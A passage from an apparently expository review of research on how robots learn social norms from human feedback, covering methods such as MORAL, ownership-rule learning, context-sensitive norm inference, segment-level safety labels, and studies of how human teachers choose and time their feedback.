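|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 1 | 1 |
| Right, right | 1 | 1 |
| Left, right | 0 | 2 |
| Right, left | 2 | 0 |

Without discounting, the acceptable policies are exactly those that get at least 1 on both scores, and the robot doesn't have to remember anything. But the scores must stay separate, because they add up to 2 in every row and their sum can't distinguish the policies. This also works only for deterministic policies, since a robot that tosses a coin at each meeting averages 1 on both scores while switching sides half the time. That matters for the softmax policies often used in reward learning.

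*MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) takes demonstrations from groups of people with different priorities and infers one reward function per group. A person then picks the better run in each of several pairs, and the method uses these answers to estimate how much weight each reward should get. It chooses the pairs whose answers should rule out the most possible weights.

In one test, a simulated robot had 50 steps to deliver packages on a 16-by-16 grid. The grid also contained people who needed help, dirty tiles, and vases that broke if the robot stepped on them. One set of demonstrations came from a program that helped people and the other from a program that cleaned, and both programs avoided the vases. After 25 comparisons, the robot usually divided its effort between delivering, helping and cleaning in roughly the requested proportions.

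A second test, on a smaller grid, compared MORAL with a method that learns a single reward from comparisons alone. The robot had to rescue six people and spend its remaining time at a fire extinguisher. With MORAL and 25 comparisons, it saved 5.8 people on average and spent 40 steps at the extinguisher. With the other method, it needed 1,000 comparisons to save 5.6 people and spent only 12 steps there. These results overstate the advantage of separate rewards, because MORAL also had 50 demonstrations and a ready-made reward for the extinguisher. Programs provided all the demonstrations and the answers to the comparisons, and replacing 10% of those answers with random ones made the results much worse.

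The vases are the best test of whether MORAL can learn a prohibition. Peschl and colleagues tried to teach a robot using only the two learned rewards to break vases, by always preferring the run that broke more. It broke fewer as training went on, because both sets of demonstrations had avoided breaking vases and no weighting of the two rewards could favour it. But the reward for deliveries did not penalise breaking vases, and the robot broke more of them as the weight on deliveries rose. MORAL adds up its rewards, so a sufficiently important task can still outweigh a norm. To protect the vases however many packages are waiting, a designer would have to set a separate limit on breakages.

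## When does broad feedback teach the wrong norm?

A robot whose reward function can express a norm still has to learn the right one, and a broad judgement can be wrong about part of what it covers.

### Wrong boundaries

Suppose five of the 25 squares in an isolation room form an anteroom just inside the door, where the robot may leave medication on a shelf. If the teacher marks the whole room as unacceptable, her label is wrong about a fifth of the squares, and the robot waits in the corridor instead of delivering the medication.

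This kind of mistake is easy to miss because a robot that wrongly stays out of a room behaves just like one that is right to stay out. If she had instead wrongly marked a room as acceptable, the robot would go in and somebody would probably object.

Once the teacher notices, she can mark the five squares as acceptable, having described the room with six judgements instead of 25. Even with more exceptions, she would never need more than 13 judgements. Either "acceptable" or "unacceptable" fits at least 13 of the 25 squares, so she could apply that label to the whole room and then correct the remaining squares, of which there are at most 12.

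But the robot must be able to store the exceptions separately from the label. Suppose it has only one weight, w, for isolation rooms. In the one-step choice from earlier, a label on a room with one door moved w from 0 to −0.25. If the teacher now makes an exception by telling the robot to enter the anteroom, w rises to about 0.03, and the robot is again slightly more likely to enter any isolation room than to stay out.

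Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2019), in *That’s Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, avoid this by writing norms as logical rules with conditions. Their robot, a Baxter with two arms, handles objects that may belong to someone. One of its rules is "forbid trash if ownedBy any", which means that it must not throw away anything that has an owner. It also keeps a list of permissions for particular objects, and it revises its rules in three situations:

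- When a person forbids an action on an object and no rule explains this, the robot starts with a rule that forbids the action on everything. It then adds conditions, such as an owner or a colour, until the rule no longer covers many objects that people have allowed.
- When a person allows something that a rule forbids, the robot looks for a description that fits this object and as few forbidden ones as possible, and cuts that part out of the rule.
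- When a person states a rule outright, the robot adopts it immediately, but adds conditions if the rule conflicts with earlier examples.

The robot narrows a stated rule but doesn't widen it. Tan and colleagues justify this with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation. Someone who says "Don't touch my stuff!" may mean only that the robot shouldn't touch it while she is using it, because people leave out details that the context supplies. She almost never means that the robot shouldn't touch anybody's stuff.

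A correction can also mean that the robot is wrong about a fact. If someone stops it from throwing away a mug that it thought nobody owned, the reason may be another norm about mugs, or the mug may have an owner. The robot revises its norms only if they conflict with more than 10% of the permissions people have given it. Otherwise it keeps the norms and raises its estimate of how likely it is that the mug has an owner.

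Tan and colleagues tested how well a robot learned rules from examples in a simulation with 20 coloured blocks, 15 of which belonged to one of three people. The robot had to learn one norm each for throwing away, picking up and collecting blocks. The table shows how often the learned rules gave the right answer. A robot that assumed everything was allowed would have been right 58% of the time.

| | Permissions for all blocks | For half | For a quarter |
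|---|---|---|---|
| Robot knows who owns what | 99.5% | 94.5% | 78.7% |
| Robot is unsure who owns what | 88.9% | 84.2% | 76.1% |

When the robot knew the owners and had permissions for at least half the blocks, its rules generally meant the same as the true ones. With less information, they often meant something quite different, although they were still correct about three-quarters of the time. A robot can therefore behave well on most objects and still have learned the wrong norm.

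In another test, the robot had to clear the blocks without breaking the norms and received a correction after each mistake. It made 6.3 mistakes on average when throwing blocks away, compared with 15 for a robot that assumed everything was allowed. When collecting blocks, it made 6.3, compared with 8.75 for the other robot.

All these figures come from judgements on single objects, so they don't show how much work a stated rule would save. In a separate simulation, Tan and colleagues gave the robot the rules from the start, but they measured only how well it identified the owners of blocks. It was right about 90% of the time with or without the rules. In a video of the robot learning from a stated rule, it is about to throw away a red object when its user says "No Baxter, that's mine!", and it then leaves his other red objects alone too. Later, a second user tells it to throw away something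 it believes belongs to the first. It refuses, but gives in when the second user claims to own the object, which shows that it can revise its beliefs quickly but is also easy to deceive.

### Changing contexts

A label can be correct at some times and wrong at others. A household robot should stay out of the bathroom while somebody is in it, but may clean the room when it is empty. If people use the bathroom for two hours a day, a permanent keep-out label is wrong for the other 22 hours.

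If the robot couldn't tell the two situations apart, ratings of single steps would partly cancel out, as with the passing norm in the last section. The simplest solution is again to include the missing fact in the robot's state, here whether the bathroom is occupied.

That requires a lot of computation. Ten rooms that can each be occupied or empty have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, so a floor of 150 squares has 153,600 combined states. A planner that considers every possible move between states does work that grows with the square of the number of states.

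Guo, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents*, separate context from state. The state contains what matters for the task, such as the robot's position. The context contains things the robot observes but doesn't control, such as who is in which room. Each norm has its own reward function over states, and so does the task. An *activation function*, which is a small neural network in their experiments, uses the current state and context to assign each reward function a weight. The weights add up to 1, and the robot acts on the weighted average of the reward functions.

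Suppose the robot's destination is worth 10 under both the task and a privacy norm, and the privacy norm also makes each bathroom square worth −5. The bathroom is where the isolation room was in the first section's example, so the robot takes the detour only if each bathroom square is worth less than about −1.3 overall. If the privacy norm has a 90% share when the bathroom is occupied, each square is worth −4.5 and the robot goes round, while a 10% share when the bathroom is empty makes each square worth −0.5 and the robot goes through.

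The robot learns the reward functions and the activation function together by searching for the values that make the demonstrator's actions most probable. For ten norms and a task, it makes eleven plans over 150 squares instead of one over 153,600 states. By Guo and colleagues' formula, this takes about 95,000 times less computation.

The saving depends on the assumption that the robot's actions don't affect the context. The robot also plans as if the current context won't change. It will walk straight in once the bathroom is free, but it can't work out that waiting two minutes would be quicker than the detour, or that knocking might help.

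Guo and colleagues tested their method in two simulations. In one, a robot waiter crossed a 15-by-15 grid to the kitchen, serving guests who wanted something and avoiding those who didn't. In the other, a supply car followed a marathon runner and was supposed to approach only when the runner stopped for a break. After learning from 500 demonstrations by a program, the robot helped about as often as the program did and seldom disturbed anyone who didn't need help.

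Three older methods for inferring rewards also learned to help when there was only one guest or one supply point. Their running time grew exponentially with the number of guests or supply points, while the new method's grew linearly. One of the older methods, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, was still faster at the sizes tested, but with five supply points it was worse at helping the runner and didn't learn when to stay away. The robot always knew who wanted what in these tests, whereas a household robot would first have to find out whether anyone was in the bathroom.

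*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) points out that the amount of bad behaviour people tolerate can also depend on context. For example, leaving the lane may be acceptable when a car is moving slowly to avoid a pothole, but the same deviation is unacceptable at high speed on a clear road. No fixed limit on time outside the lane fits both cases, but a person can watch each drive and accept or reject it. A robot could learn the difference from these judgements if its record of each drive included the speed and any obstacles.

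### One bad moment in a long run

A person who rejects a whole drive doesn't say which part was wrong. If a robot spends two seconds of a 20-second delivery in the isolation room, the teacher is right to reject the delivery. But a robot that applies her rejection to every moment will also penalize the 18 harmless seconds, which are 90% of the drive. This is the same credit assignment problem that reaction-time delay causes in TAMER, but over a much longer stretch.

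*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) studies a teacher who calls a segment unsafe if any moment in it is unsafe. The probability that a segment is safe is then the product of the probabilities that its moments are safe. Fitting these probabilities directly to the labels makes learning unstable because the products become tiny. If the robot gives each of 100 moments a 95% chance of being safe, the whole segment has a 0.6% chance.

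They therefore copy each segment's label to every moment in it and rely on the errors to average out. With enough labels, a state's estimated chance of being safe approaches the share of its appearances that are in safe segments. The robot treats a state as unsafe if this share is below half. An unsafe state can never appear in a safe segment, so the only possible error is to treat a safe state as unsafe.

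In an invented example, the robot enters the isolation room in 30 of 100 deliveries. It always starts at its charging dock. It passes the square outside the room's door on those 30 deliveries and on ten others.

| Square | Accepted runs | Rejected runs | Share accepted | What the robot concludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charging dock | 70 | 30 | 70% | safe |
| Outside the door | 10 | 30 | 25% | unsafe (wrong) |
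| Isolation room | 0 | 30 | 0% | unsafe |

Averaging marks the charging dock as safe because the robot starts there whether or not it goes on to break the norm. It still marks the square outside the door as unsafe, and with 10,000 deliveries of the same kind the share would still be 25%. To correct this, the robot would need more runs in which it passed the door without going in. If it had entered the room in 60 of the 100 deliveries, even the dock would have been marked as unsafe.

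Chirra and colleagues expect such errors to shrink with more data or shorter segments. More data removes chance errors, but it can't separate two things that nearly always occur together. Shorter segments are more reliable, and Chirra and colleagues show that the error is guaranteed to disappear only when each segment is a single step.

The errors at least make the robot cautious. If the labels are correct and cover every state, a robot that stays within the limit on its learned costs also stays within the true limit. In one simulated task that restricted where the robot could go, a robot trained with whole-run labels had violations on 1.9% of steps. It earned about 80% as much reward as the best run of a method that knew the true costs, which had violations on 0.4% of steps.

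Whole-run labels didn't suit every task. In the driving simulations, an untrained car drove so badly that an evaluator would have rejected every long segment, so the researchers used single-step labels. They also used single-step labels where the obstacles were small and the robot touched them only briefly. A program gave all the feedback, so the labels contained no human errors.

*SafeMIL* (2025) also relies on averaging, but over groups of partial runs. If we cut a rejected 20-second run into ten two-second pieces and only one contains the violation, a random piece has a 90% chance of missing it. A group of 50 pieces from many such runs has only a 0.5% chance of containing no violation, and its average cost should be higher than that of a group from ordinary runs. Large groups therefore make up for mislabelled pieces, but they also can't show that the square outside the door is harmless.

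TraCeS instead tries to learn when the violation happened. It writes the probability that the robot hasn't yet broken the norm as a product of factors between 0 and 1, one for each step. If this probability drops from 95% to 10% as the robot crosses the threshold, that step has a factor of about 0.1, while harmless steps have factors near 1. A neural network learns the factors from labels on whole runs, using a summary of the run up to each step. Steps that are also common in accepted runs tend to get factors near 1.

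The method assumes that a violation can't be undone, which makes labels on partial runs useful. If a run is acceptable up to step 20 and unacceptable by step 40, the first violation lies between steps 21 and 40. A teacher could keep halving that interval with further labels. Once she has rejected a 20-second run, four more judgements are enough to find the two-second stretch with the first violation.

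Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 simulated tasks, where it learned to satisfy the constraints without knowing the cost of any action or the limit on total cost. They caution that the factors are a signal for controlling the robot and needn't match the true cost of each step. This is sensible, because several explanations may fit the labels on whole runs equally well.

### Whole runs, segments and single steps

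*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) compares different spans of feedback under otherwise equal conditions. The researchers divided each run of H steps into m equal segments, so a simulated teacher judges the whole run at once when m = 1 and every step when m = H. After each segment, the teacher gives either a "good" or "bad" label or the segment's total reward, R, with some noise. The probability of a "good" label is 1/(1 + exp(−R)). The researchers measured how much reward the robot lost during training compared with the best policy.

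With good-or-bad labels, dividing runs into more segments reduced the loss greatly. With totals, it made little difference.

A robot learns little from good-or-bad labels on long segments because the labels are nearly always the same. Suppose each step of one route is worth 0.5 and each step of another is worth 0.4. Over 20 steps, the routes are worth 10 and 8, and the teacher calls each one "good" more than 99.9% of the time. Over four steps, they are worth 2 and 1.6, and she calls them "good" 88% and 83% of the time, so the robot can gradually learn which is better.

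Du and colleagues prove that the loss can grow with exp(Hr/2m), where H is the number of steps in a run, r is the largest possible reward for one step, and m is the number of labeled segments per run. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid roughly this growth in the worst case. Their simulated runs had 100 steps with r = 0.5, so the factor is about 72 billion for labels on whole runs and 3.5 for labels on 20 segments. Typical tasks may be much easier than the worst case, but the loss in their simulation also rose steeply with fewer than 20 segments.

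Totals don't have this problem, because the robot can tell a total of 10 from a total of 8. Shorter segments provide more totals, but each covers less behaviour. These two effects cancel out when the robot is choosing between policies, because it only needs to estimate the reward of a whole run. The span of feedback therefore matters most when the feedback has few possible answers.

*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same contrast for robots that learn weights on features. Liu, Wang and colleagues also let segments differ in length. When they fixed the number of segments at four or six, equal segments led to the lowest loss, because one long segment raises the loss more than several short ones lower it. They leave open whether a better algorithm could benefit from unequal segments. A teacher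 may still prefer to cut a run at natural points, such as a doorway, because the resulting segments are easier to judge.

These results support shorter segments for general ratings, but they apply less well to prohibitions. In both studies, a label depends on the total reward, so a pleasant trip down the corridor can make up for a moment in the isolation room. The teacher in Chirra and colleagues' paper rejects a segment for a single violation, which is closer to how someone enforces a norm, and their analysis also favours short segments. A hospital cannot simply ask for totals instead because, as Chirra and colleagues point out, people are less consistent when they give numbers.

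### Missing the reason for a norm

Feedback on single steps identifies which step was wrong, but it can leave out why. Suppose the isolation room is off limits because the robot could carry an infection to other patients. The teacher corrects the robot at the door until it never goes in. Then a nurse hands it a used tray through the doorway, and it spreads the infection by taking the tray to another ward, even though it has followed every correction.

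Arnold and Scheutz (2023) argue in *Understanding the spirit of a norm* that rigid interpretation often misses the spirit of a norm. They consider purely data-driven methods, including reinforcement learning, inadequate for capturing it when robots interact with people in real time, and want robots to combine learning from data with common-sense inference. Singh and Singh (2023) describe a related tension in *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems*. Agents have to respect norms but also deviate from them when blind obedience would make things worse, as when a patient in the isolation room urgently needs the medication the robot is carrying.

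More corrections at the door would not help, because they fit "stay out of this room" and "don't spread infection" equally well. A correction about the tray would distinguish the two rules. The data-driven approach could therefore work in principle, but it needs corrections from situations that may be rare and where a mistake may do serious harm.

The teacher could give her reason instead. Karalus, Halilovic and Lindner, in *Explanations In, Explanations Out*, imagine a man watching football while a robot is about to pass in front of him. If he only says no, the robot can't tell whether he objects because it would block his view or because it would come too close to him. The difference matters because a route right behind his chair would keep his view clear but still bring the robot too close. If he says "You should not go this way, because I am watching the game", the robot can attribute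 his objection to the blocked view and leave the weight it gives to personal space unchanged.

Their system builds on methods like TAMER and uses the explanation to infer which feature prompted the feedback. In earlier work, Karalus and Lindner found that a robot learned faster when people could also give counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have had to be different. The results were preliminary, so it isn't clear how large the benefit would be with ordinary teachers.

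The robot can also explain its decisions to the teacher. Karalus and colleagues use LIME, a technique for finding which parts of an input most affected a decision, to highlight the area of the map that caused a detour. If LIME highlights the man's field of vision, the robot has learned what he meant. If it highlights the space around his chair, he can correct the robot before it takes a route where the difference matters.

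A reason is useful only if the robot has a corresponding feature. "That's mine" works for Tan and colleagues' robot because its rules can refer to owners. The man's reason was that he was watching the game, but the robot stored a rule about his field of vision. Unless it can also tell whether he is watching something, it will keep making the detour after the game ends.

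## How specific is the feedback that people choose to give?

In the examples so far, teachers gave whatever feedback the example needed, but real teachers choose whether to comment on a whole delivery or on one step, and whether to say only "bad" or also what to do instead. If they choose consistently, the kind of feedback they give is also evidence about what they want.

*On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics* (Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues, 2024) examines how these choices change when a robot makes a mistake. Participants watched six videos, each about 20 seconds long, of a robot arm making a salad by picking up cups of ingredients and pouring them into a bowl. In two videos, it added lettuce or tomatoes correctly. In the other four, it poured dishwasher pods into the salad, poured from an empty cup, failed to close its gripper on the tomatoes, or spilled onion outside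 the bowl.

After each video, participants gave feedback to help the robot perform better. One group of 32 chose between a rating ("good" or "bad") and an instruction from a menu of seven (four directions of movement, opening the gripper, closing it, and "none"). The other group, of 30, typed whatever they liked. Everyone also marked the start and end of the part of the video that their feedback was about, which could be a single instant or the whole video. They could give up to five pieces of feedback per video, but the first group couldn't mix ratings and instructions within one video. Finally, they scored the robot's performance from 1 (excellent) to 5 (very poor), which the researchers used as a measure of how severe each mistake was.

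| | Ratings or instructions | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Time window, mistakes against successes | narrower (p < 0.001) | narrower (p = 0.043) |
| Time window, correlation with severity | −0.287 | −0.089 (not significant) |
| Richness, mistakes against successes | more instructions (p < 0.001) | longer comments (p < 0.001) |
| Richness, relation to severity | more instructions (p < 0.001) | longer comments (correlation 0.119) |
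| Teaching time, mistakes against successes | longer (p < 0.001) | no clear difference (p = 0.672) |
| Teaching time, correlation with severity | 0.141 | −0.030 (not significant) |

### Narrower windows for mistakes

A narrow window means fine-grained feedback, though Huang and colleagues use the word "granularity" inconsistently. They call narrow windows "finer" when they define the measure, but "lower granularity" in their hypotheses and most of their results.

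With ratings and instructions, people marked narrower windows for mistakes than for successes, and narrower windows still when they thought the robot had done worse. The Kendall rank correlation, which compares pairs of observations, was −0.287. If there were no ties, the worse performance would have got the narrower window in about 64% of pairs, compared with 50% if severity made no difference. A robot therefore couldn't tell much about the severity of a mistake from one window. Huang and colleagues don't say whether they included the two successful videos in this calculation. If they did, the correlation partly reflects the difference between mistakes and successes.

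The evidence from free text is much weaker. The data were only about 2.3 times as likely if mistakes affect the window as if they don't. The test also assumes independent observations, but each person commented on all six videos, so this borderline result deserves little weight.

People may mark narrower windows for mistakes because a mistake, such as the gripper failing to close, happens at a particular moment, whereas a successful run is good from start to finish. The form of the feedback could also explain some of the difference, since people tended to give instructions after mistakes and ratings after successes. An instruction like "close gripper" only makes sense at the moment when the gripper should close, while a rating like "good" can apply to any length of video. Comparing the windows for "good" and "bad" ratings alone would test this explanation.

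This could also help explain the weaker effect in free text, where comments aren't tied to single movements. Some people who wrote about the successful runs commented on most of the video, while others picked out a short segment or one action. They found things to improve even in these runs. One person would have started with the tomatoes, and another wanted the robot to pour into the centre of the bowl.

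A window can solve much of the problem with the rejected 20-second delivery from the last section. If the teacher marks the two seconds in the isolation room, the robot doesn't have to penalise the other 18. But people may mark the moment when they see a mistake, which can be later than its cause. For example, they may mark the pour, when the onion misses the bowl, though the robot may have moved the cup to the wrong place a few seconds before.

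### Richer feedback and teaching time

People generally gave richer feedback about mistakes. Those with a menu tended to choose instructions, which have seven possible answers, over ratings, which have two. Those who typed freely wrote longer comments, even after the researchers subtracted the length of each person's shortest comment to adjust for how wordy that person was.

The length of a comment is only a rough measure of how much the robot could learn from it. Many people described a mistake without saying how to fix it, as in "the robot missed the bowl, spilling onions". A few encouraged the robot after it failed to grip the tomatoes, including one who wrote "you'll get it next time". An algorithm that scored only the tone of that remark would count it as praise for the failure.

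People with a menu also spent longer teaching after a mistake. People who typed wrote more about mistakes but did not take noticeably longer, perhaps because it takes time to think of something to say about a run that went well. Their data were about five times as likely if mistakes make no difference to teaching time as if they do. Participants found free text more expressive than the menu, but the difference in ease of use was not significant.

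### The dishwasher pods

People judged the dishwasher pods to be the worst mistake, with an average score of 4.3 out of 5. They generally gave more instructions when the robot did worse, but they chose a plain "bad" more often for the pods than for any other mistake. One participant, who usually liked to give clear instructions, explained that "it is not about movements, more like not knowing a concept". Others treated the mistake as a wrong movement and directed the arm to a cup with the right ingredient.

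Teachers couldn't use any of the listed instructions to explain that dishwasher pods aren't food. "Move to left" might lead the arm to the lettuce this time, but the pods could be on the left next time. Saying "bad" at least avoids suggesting that the robot's only mistake was moving the wrong way. People in the free-text group could write "Dishwasher pods do not belong in this salad", which directly identifies the pods as the problem.

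People with the most general objection therefore sometimes chose the least informative answer available. A robot that took every plain "bad" as a sign of a minor fault would misread them. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one video and a few people's explanations, but the problem probably isn't limited to salads. For example, a nurse with only a joystick and a "bad" button can't tell a delivery robot about infection.

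The study has other limits. It used recorded videos, so nobody's feedback changed what the robot did next. The task was cooking, and none of the mistakes broke a rule about how to treat other people. Huang and colleagues caution that people may teach differently in person, over a longer period, with a robot that improves.

### Teaching norms to a robot that improves

*Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching*, the interactive study with a simulated healthcare robot, is closer to norm learning in both respects. In this study, 89.5% of participants used both instruction and evaluation. They chose between the two based on the difficulty of the task, the robot's latest action and its progress so far. According to Huang and colleagues' summary of the results, people instructed less often as the robot made fewer inappropriate responses.

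*When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies* (Chi and Malle, 2023) found that people's growing trust in the robot affected how specific they chose to make their feedback. The experiment in *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* linked this choice to how expert the robot seemed. These findings come from the same research group, so they support each other less strongly than independent studies would.

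It makes sense for a teacher to instruct a robot when it is a beginner and evaluate its choices once it is an expert. Suppose exactly one of seven actions is right, and the robot proposes the one it thinks most likely. A beginner considers all seven equally likely. An instruction naming the right action carries 2.8 bits of information, but a "yes" or "no" to the robot's proposal carries only 0.6 on average, because the usual "no" leaves six possibilities. An advanced learner gives its proposal a 95% chance of being right and splits the other 5% equally among the rest. An instruction then carries about 0.4 bits and an evaluation about 0.3, so the teacher loses little by switching to evaluations if the robot's confidence is justified.

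The change also means the robot shouldn't compare feedback from different stages of training as if nothing else had changed. A teacher who gave the robot instructions at the first isolation room and only said "no" at the tenth may have objected just as strongly both times. The kind of feedback she gives depends on how the robot has behaved so far, much as the ratings in the virtual-dog experiment depended on what people had come to expect.

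Teachers can also misjudge that record. *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners* (Chi and Malle, 2024) randomly assigned people either to teach a virtual healthcare robot or to supervise it. Over 15 trials, the robot went from making many mistakes to making almost none. Teachers were more resilient than supervisors to the initial loss of trust. They also came to trust the robot more on additional tasks and took more of the credit for its improvement, even when it learned slowly.

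But the experimenters controlled the robot's performance, so the teachers were at least partly wrong to think they had caused the improvement. If trust leads people to give fewer instructions, and that trust extends to tasks they haven't taught, a hospital robot that has become good at passing people in corridors may get only brief ratings when it first encounters an isolation room, even though it hasn't yet learned how to behave there.

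### When specific feedback has no effect

People may also stop giving specific feedback because it doesn't seem to work. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006), one of the first studies of how people train a learning agent, observed this. Its 18 participants taught Sophie, a video game character, to bake a cake in a kitchen with about 10,000 possible states. They could reward or punish Sophie at any time by dragging the mouse up or down, with values from −1 to 1. They could also give feedback about a particular object, such as the bowl or the tray, by clicking on it first.

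The researchers told the players that they could send only feedback and couldn't tell Sophie what to do, but many tried to anyway. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the bowl or tray while it sat empty on the shelf. They couldn't have been praising anything useful Sophie had done with it, so they apparently meant "use this next". Eight players gave fewer than half of their object-specific rewards to the last object Sophie had used.

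The algorithm, however, applied every reward to what had just happened. Suppose a nurse in the hospital clicks on the corridor and sends a reward to mean "go that way", just as the robot has turned towards the isolation room. Although her feedback is quite specific, the same algorithm would wrongly credit the turn.

The algorithm also ignored which object a player had clicked on. Many players used object-specific rewards early in training but later stopped, and several said in interviews that these rewards didn't seem to be working. A robot that looked only at the end of training would have inferred that these players preferred general feedback, when they had tried specific feedback and found that it made no difference.

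The number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training, and some players said they gave more once they realised that their feedback was helping. On average, 69.8% of rewards were positive. Most players already favoured positive rewards in the first quarter, before Sophie was behaving correctly, so Sophie's later good behaviour can't fully explain the preference. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people wanted to encourage Sophie, or that they stopped punishing because it had no visible effect.

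People teaching a robot respond to visible signs of learning even when the robot isn't learning. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, classified 20 studies by how often the robot updated what it knew (never, once after the session, at intervals during it, or continuously) and compared this with how often it appeared to learn. In several studies, people exaggerated their actions, changed their demonstrations and adjusted their timing to suit a robot that had scripted movements or a responsive gaze but wasn't learning.

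In another study that Dallas and colleagues reviewed, a robot moved to a new position between demonstrations, although it would learn from them only after the session. People who taught this robot thought it more important to vary their demonstrations than people whose robot stayed still. A misleading appearance can therefore help, but it can also waste effort. Dallas and colleagues selected the 20 studies from a single reference list and describe their work as preliminary, so it shows that such mismatches happen but not how common they are.

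Their comparison suggests that the designer of a norm-learning robot can record when the reward function changes and when the teacher first sees a change in behaviour. If the teacher switches from instructions to brief ratings before the reward function has changed at all, she does so because of what she believes about the robot, not because of anything it has learned.

### The same score for different reasons

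Teachers can also make the same kind of feedback more or less general. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies* (2025), Georgiou, Wang and colleagues asked people to score a robot playing the card game Set. Each card has a number, a shape, a colour and a fill. Three cards form a set if each of these features is either the same on all three cards or different on all three. A board of 12 cards had 220 possible choices of three, and only one was correct.

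The 36 participants scored each of the robot's choices from 1 to 10. They gave almost every correct answer full marks, but they gave partial credit differently. The researchers fitted each person's scores with two quantities, the number of chosen cards that belonged to the correct answer and the number of features that satisfied the rule. Nine people's scores depended significantly only on the number of cards, seven people's only on the number of features, and 20 people's on both.

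The number of correct cards is specific to the board, while the number of features that satisfy the rule concerns the general rules of the game. Suppose the robot chooses two of the three correct cards, but only one feature satisfies the rule. On its next attempt, it chooses none of the correct cards, but three features satisfy the rule. A teacher who counts correct cards will think the robot got worse, and one who counts features will think it improved, even though both teachers are consistent and each is judging a single move.

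The difference had large effects in simulation. Georgiou and colleagues used each person's fitted formula to score moves on 10 million smaller boards, then trained a neural network on each set of scores. On 1,000 new boards, the networks found the correct answer 62.9% of the time on average, but individual networks ranged from 3.2% to 100%. Networks based on the formulas of people who knew about machine learning, or who had played Set before, were not significantly better.

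A network needs only the three chosen cards to work out whether their features satisfy the rule, but to count correct cards it has to find the answer on the board. That might explain some of the range. The simulation also extended a simple formula to millions of boards that nobody had scored, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about live teaching. But they are a reason to doubt that any sensible, consistent scoring method will work. The same problem would arise if one nurse scored a robot's deliveries by how close it came to the station and another scored them by how many norms it followed.

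### What the robot should infer

Ho, Cushman and colleagues argue in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* that people use rewards and punishments to communicate with a learner, and that how they do so depends on what they expect of the learner. On this view, the robot should treat the specificity of feedback as part of the message and try to infer why this teacher chose that level of detail at this stage of training, given the buttons available.

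A narrow window is good evidence of when something happened, but only weak evidence that it was a mistake. In a hypothetical example, a robot fails on 20% of its runs, and its teacher marks a narrow window on 60% of the failures and 30% of the successes. A marked window therefore raises the chance that the run was a failure only from 20% to 33%. This might help the robot interpret an ambiguous remark such as "you'll get it next time", but if the teacher has also said "bad", the window is mainly useful for showing which part of the run to examine.

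The robot shouldn't use the length of the window people mark to infer how broadly a norm applies. People who mark two seconds at a door may be pointing to the moment when a general rule was broken. The rules people state directly are a better guide to a norm's breadth. Malle and colleagues showed 80 people pictures of places such as a library or a restaurant and asked them to list either what one is supposed to do there or what one is not allowed to do. For each of eight scenes, the researchers took the ten most common answers of each kind. Of the 80 prescriptions, 70 appeared for only one scene, compared with 37 of the 80 prohibitions.

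More than half of the common prohibitions applied to at least one other scene, while only an eighth of the prescriptions did. If this pattern holds for corrections, a robot should treat "don't do that" as more likely than "do this" to reflect a rule that applies elsewhere. This would be only a starting assumption, since people were listing rules for pictures, not correcting a robot.

The robot also needs to learn each teacher's habits. If a teacher rates everything, the robot can infer little from a plain "bad" about why she objects. If she normally gives instructions, the same answer may mean that she couldn't find one that fit, as with the dishwasher pods. In that case, the robot should avoid the action for now and ask what was wrong with it, preferably in a form that lets her name an object or a type of room. If she names one, the robot's next step should visibly take her answer into account,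 or she may reasonably decide that being specific isn't worth the effort.

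## What does feedback cost the teacher, and how can a robot ask for less?

The effort of teaching depends on the number of judgements, the time each one takes, and the mental work it requires. Reducing one can increase another. For example, a nurse can mark a room on the floor plan instead of correcting the robot several times at the room's doors, but she first has to find the plan and decide whether the whole room should be off limits.

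Researchers can easily count judgements, and in simulations they usually report no other measure of the teacher's effort. Time is harder to compare across studies, because some researchers time only the answer and others include the time spent watching the robot. Many measure mental workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire in which people rate a task on scales including mental demand, effort and frustration.

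### Mental workload

*Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) measured workload in two other ways. While teaching, people had to press a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink, and a slow reaction suggested that teaching left them little attention to spare. They also rated their mental effort on a nine-point scale after trying each type of feedback.

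Half of the 144 participants taught a simulated lunar lander to land between two flags, and the other half captioned images. In the lander task, each person demonstrated landings by steering with four keys, rated whole landings thumbs up or down, chose the better of two landings, and marked the best part of a landing with a slider. Marking the best part, or its equivalent for images, was the most demanding and least usable type of feedback. Demonstrations and thumbs up or down ratings were the least demanding.

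The result matters for granularity because people use a thumb to rate the whole landing and the slider to mark part of it. Finding the relevant part seems to take more effort than judging the whole. The slider also offers more possible answers (55 sections in a ten-step run), but that can't fully explain the difference, because demonstrations offer even more choices and people found them easy. Part of the difficulty may be that the "best part" of a landing is an odd thing to look for. The two seconds a robot spends in an isolation room should be easier to identify.

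### Time per judgement

Giving people more possible answers adds very little time. In *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) asked 90 crowdworkers to watch 200 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. Half rated each clip good or bad, and the other half rated it from 0 to 10. The study took an average of 29 minutes and 22 seconds with the good-or-bad rating and 29 minutes and 56 seconds with the longer scale, a difference of 0.17 seconds per clip. The researchers inferred that the longer scale needed little extra effort, though they didn't measure mental workload.

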